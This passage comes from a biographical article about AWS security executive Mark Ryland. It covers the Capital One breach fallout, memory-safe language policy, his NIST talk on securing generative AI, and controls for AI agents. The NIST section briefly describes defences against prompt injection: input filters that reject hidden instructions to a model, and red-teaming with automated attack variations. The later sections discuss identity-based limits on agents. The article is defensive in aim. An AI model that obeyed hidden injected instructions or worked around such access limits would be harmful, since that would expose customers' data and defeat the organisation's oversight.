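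Nitro did not stop the intruder, who had valid credentials and did not need to break into the host. Schmidt answered for AWS in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, which CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quoted. He blamed the bank's misconfigured firewall and its overly broad permissions, and wrote that request forgery "was not the primary factor". According to CIO Dive, he also promised customers more help, including scans for exposed firewalls.

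Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren were not satisfied and wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, asking it to investigate Amazon. They pointed out that Google had protected its cloud against such forged requests since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that researchers had warned about the weakness in AWS for years. They concluded, in a statement from Wyden's office, that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft. AWS called their letter baseless. Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, blamed the bank and fined it $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving to the cloud and for being slow to correct the problem (OCC, 2020).

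Capital One was a large company with specialist staff and still got the permissions wrong, so "a little bit of care" was too optimistic, and Ryland's caveat holds up better than his prediction. But one breach can't refute a claim about almost every case, and nobody knows how the same bank would have fared in its own data centres. The senators also had a point, since AWS could have limited the damage from the bank's mistake. BTW Media's *Capital One's metadata breach* records that on 19 November 2019 AWS released a second version of the metadata service with protections against forged requests. At first, customers had to choose to require the new version, either on each machine or through their own rules. Declarative policies later let them make that the default for new machines across all their accounts.

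## AI security, public policy and the move to Istari Digital, 2023 to 2026

Ryland's biographies differ on when he stopped running the Office of the CISO, the team that deals with customers for AWS's security leadership. According to 2025 biographies from the National Cryptologic Foundation and KBKAST, he ran it from 2018 to 2023 and then became Director, AWS Security. In May 2026, however, Istari Digital credited him with eight years at AWS Security as the office's "Founder & Director".

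The earlier date has better support. He was already "director, Amazon Security" when he gave the interview in late November 2023 for ITWeb's *Talking S3 buckets, encryption and honeypots with AWS* (2024). He used the same title on slides in 2024, and CIO Dive called him director of security at Amazon in June 2025. According to the 2025 biographies, he still collaborated closely with the office, which suggests he no longer ran it.

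However, INCIBE billed him as the office's director for a talk on 22 October 2024. This is weak evidence, because conference organisers often reuse old biographies. The Catholic Information Center's 2026 statement that he had held the post "until recently" is harder to explain. He may have gone back to the old title in his last months at AWS, but no source records this. Istari's figure of eight years fits his whole time in AWS Security, which he joined in early 2018 and left in 2026. The announcement probably applied his best-known title to that whole period.

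### Between regulators and engineers

In the new job Ryland still reported to the AWS CISO, but he concentrated on public policy, regulators and public-sector customers. He told KBKAST that people in these negotiations tend to ask for a particular solution, and that he could often meet their underlying need another way. As at the Office of the CISO, he also took outsiders' concerns back to AWS's engineers. For example, the team behind a storage service naturally listens to the people who manage storage, so he would tell the team which version of a planned feature a customer's security staff would prefer.

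Digital sovereignty, meaning control over where data goes and which country's authorities can reach it, came up more and more, especially in Europe. Ryland said AWS had always kept customers' data in the location they chose but had processed some information about the customers, such as billing records, in the United States. The European Sovereign Cloud, which AWS was about to launch, would keep everything in Europe, from opening an account to paying the bill. Its parent company would still be American, however, and would still have to answer to American courts.

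Ryland also represented Amazon in three industry bodies. He sat on the governing board of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the security of open-source software. The other two were the Frontier Model Forum, where companies that build the most advanced AI models work together on safety, and the Coalition for Secure AI, which develops shared guidance and tools for protecting AI systems. His biographies list these roles but don't describe what he did in them.

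### Memory-safe languages

When KBKAST asked about policymakers who stick rigidly to a policy, Ryland gave the example of memory-safe programming languages. A programmer who uses C or C++ manages memory by hand. If a program sets aside room for 16 characters and then accepts 40 without checking, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker can choose those characters to take control of the machine. Languages such as Java, Python and Rust prevent most errors of this kind.

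In August 2023 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and four other federal bodies asked the public how to make open-source software more secure. *Office of the National Cyber Director Requests Public Comment* (2023) listed wider use of memory-safe languages first among its focus areas. Ryland said AWS replied that these languages were no panacea. Rust, for example, has an "unsafe" mode in which the programmer takes over from the automatic checks. Programmers sometimes need it to exchange blocks of memory with a C library, because Rust's compiler can't check what the C code does.

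AWS also recommended automated reasoning, its name for using software to construct mathematical proofs about programs, which is part of a wider field called formal methods. Unlike a test, which runs a program on a selection of inputs, a proof covers every input. In the example above, a tool would try to prove that the program never writes a 17th character, however long the input is. If the proof fails, the tool can often produce an input that causes the error. The same approach works for other properties, such as whether a program ever grants access to someone who should not have it.

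AWS had used the technique to prove that its boot code, the C software that starts a machine, was memory safe for every boot configuration and every possible boot source. It also maintains Kani, a tool for verifying the unsafe parts of Rust programs. So AWS based its advice on practical experience, and it was also recommending something it was unusually good at. A proof covers only the properties someone has thought to state, and few programmers know how to write one.

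Ryland recalled that officials were "super positive" and that the paper they eventually published was "much broader", covering formal methods and taking a more nuanced position on languages. ONCD released the paper, *Back to the Building Blocks*, on 26 February 2024. It did cover formal methods, and the passages that OODA Loop reproduced are close to AWS's argument. ONCD wrote that formal methods could assure developers that whole classes of vulnerabilities were absent, "even beyond memory safety bugs", but noted that use of these methods remained limited after decades of study.

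But ONCD did not change its order of priorities. It treated formal methods and memory-safe hardware as complementary approaches, and called the adoption of memory-safe languages "one of the most impactful actions" that manufacturers could take. It also added little nuance, conceding in its fact sheet that a memory-safe language might not be feasible "in some distinct situations" (ONCD, 2024). That exception covers projects that can't use such a language, whereas AWS had warned about problems that can still arise in projects that do.

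The warning itself was sound. An analysis of critical open-source projects published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre found that developers who needed to turn off memory safety for low-level work could introduce vulnerabilities into code written in otherwise safe languages. It also examined the dependencies of three projects written in memory-safe languages and found that all three relied on components written in unsafe ones.

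AWS's share of the credit is harder to determine. The government received 107 submissions, according to the *Summary of the 2023 Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2024) by OS3I, the federal working group behind the request. "A number of respondents" argued for formal methods. The working group quoted two of them on this point, Wesley and Weston Pan, and did not name AWS. OpenSSF (2023), on whose board Ryland represented Amazon, sent its own response, which Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype led. ONCD also consulted specialists at workshops on the security of space systems. Ryland's description of the published policy is therefore mostly right, but AWS was one of several parties pressing for the change.

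### Flaws that nobody can patch

Ryland's other documented contribution to federal policy in this period concerned AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for US agencies, and many companies follow it too. In *Secure Development of GenAI Systems*, presented at a NIST online workshop, Ryland (2024) explained how AWS thought developers should secure generative AI, which produces text, images or code. He focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt and build applications on.

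Programmers can fix a security flaw in ordinary software by changing the faulty lines of code and releasing a patch. A large model can't be fixed this way because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using huge amounts of data, and developers usually can't identify the few that cause a particular mistake. They could retrain the model on better data, but Ryland considered large models "too expensive to rebuild frequently".

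If an update exposed a flaw, he wanted developers to be able to roll users back to the previous version while looking for a fix. This works well when the update introduced the problem, but it doesn't help if the flaw comes from training data that every version has used.

Ryland also wanted every layer of the system to filter its inputs and outputs. For example, a shop's AI assistant might answer questions about orders. The application looks up the customer's order, combines it with the question into a prompt, and processes the model's response before the customer sees it. One filter might reject a question that contains hidden instructions to the model, and another might remove a different customer's address from the answer. The flaw stays in the model, though, so an attacker can still exploit it with wording that the filters miss.

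When particular data causes the problem, such as private records that should never have been in the training set, Ryland suggested "disgorgement", which means removing what the model learned from that data. One method is to train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data. The developer can then retrain only the part that used the bad records, but has to plan for this before training starts. Whatever the remedy, Ryland wanted developers to apply what they had learned to their next model.

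Much of the presentation adapted familiar security practice. He divided responsibility among the owners of the data and the model, the developers who fine-tune it or build applications on it, and the company that provides the computers. This extends the cloud's older split between provider and customer to more parties, which makes it easier for each to assume that another has dealt with a problem. He classed model weights as sensitive data that no person needs to access directly, much as AWS's Nitro servers keep administrators out. He recommended testing with both human experts and automated tools that try many variations of an attack. He gave no measurements of how well any of this worked and told the audience to "understand and accept today's limitations" of the technology.

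Ryland had arranged his advice under the four headings of NIST's existing framework for secure software development. In July 2024 NIST published Special Publication 800-218A, which adds recommendations for AI models to that framework, including how to protect training data and model weights. Ryland's slides had covered both subjects, but they were common concerns by then, so the overlap does not prove that he influenced the text.

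### Agents and checkpoints

By June 2025, companies were moving from models that answer questions to agentic AI, which carries out tasks by using other software. Ryland told CIO Dive that month that the main difficulty for security staff was that these systems are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different results. "That's something that computer people have never been accustomed to," he said.

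He advised companies to put deterministic checkpoints around AI agents. An agent runs under an identity, like an employee's account, and conventional access rules limit what that identity can reach. If the rules let it read the sales records but not the payroll, a request for the payroll always fails, whatever the model's output. In 2012 he had taught programmers to restrict ordinary software the same way. He also advised companies to treat an agent like a person who can make mistakes, and thought human supervision would remain important "for a while".

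This is sensible advice because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it limits only what the agent can reach. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email can still send the wrong record to the wrong person without breaking any access rule. The access rules also have to be tight, and Capital One's were not.

Ryland thought AI was already useful to security teams. A trainee analyst could query monitoring tools in plain English, and when someone reported a problem, an AI system could gather similar past cases that a text search might miss. Amazon's application security team also used AI to generate tests. But he worried about how future experts would learn if tools took over the routine work that people had always trained on. He said the industry had to "find a way" to keep training them, but he didn't suggest one.

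In the KBKAST episode, which aired on 17 December 2025, Ryland said the share of companies using advanced agentic AI was "probably still not a high percentage" and might take a few years to become one. But he thought adoption was more or less inevitable because the efficiency gains were so large, and he compared it to the move to the cloud.

He encouraged companies to experiment, arguing that most such decisions are "two-way doors", Amazon's phrase for choices that a company can reverse. If an agent didn't work out, the company could try something else two months later. But some of what an agent does in the meantime, such as sending payments or emails, is harder to reverse than the decision to use it.

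His most specific prediction was that AI might finally let governments and companies retire some 30-year-old systems, the kind he had complained about to Congress in 2015. Vendors had long sold tools to translate COBOL programs into newer languages, but he estimated that about 80% of a typical conversion was easy and the other 20% so hard that customers often gave up. He expected AI to write code for those hard cases. He recommended checkpoints at each phase, so that a customer could return to the previous one, and a permanent copy of the old data. AWS had just announced new features for a service that does this work, and Ryland named no customer that had finished a conversion with it.

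### Istari Digital

Istari Digital announced on 26 May 2026 that Ryland had joined as vice president of artificial intelligence to lead its work on agents. He had spent almost fifteen years at AWS. Will Roper, a former assistant secretary of the US Air Force who oversaw its technology purchases, founded and runs Istari, which the Catholic Information Center describes as an early-stage company.

Istari's business depends on the difficulty of sharing design data between companies that build aircraft and weapons. Thousands of suppliers work on a large defence programme, often with incompatible design tools and behind separate firewalls. Their engineers can email a file to another company, but they can't easily automate the exchange without exposing trade secrets or breaking security rules. For example, an aircraft manufacturer may need the latest weight of an engine to update its calculations,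 but the engine's maker doesn't want to hand over the whole design.

The company's software connects these organisations' data and AI agents without collecting everything in one place. Each participant keeps its own data and can withdraw access, and the system records where each piece of information came from. Istari says the connections can also cross classification boundaries, which separate secret material from the rest. Agents make this harder because a program that moves between companies needs a reliable identity and limits that every participant will accept. Ryland had worked on similar problems in identity systems and standards at Microsoft.

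A public trial was under way when Ryland joined Istari. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force and Istari Digital unveil Industry Øne* lists fifteen organisations with Air Force contracts to take part, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Rolls-Royce and the laboratory itself. They are to connect live engineering data across the defence industry. The programme has yet to show that the method works at this scale, and most descriptions of it come from Istari. GovConWire's *Former AWS Executive Mark Ryland Joins Istari Digital as VP of AI* reports that the company also won a prototype agreement earlier in 2026 for software that helps military planners model and simulate missions.

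In the announcement, Ryland said agents offered an enormous opportunity, but only if organisations could preserve "trust, control, and accountability" when AI began to work in real missions. In practice, control might mean the measures he recommended to CIO Dive: a fixed identity for each agent, firm limits on its access and a person to supervise it. It is less clear who should be accountable when one company's agent acts on another's data and something goes wrong, and Ryland did not say. He apparently still held the post in early December 2026, as no news of a departure had appeared.
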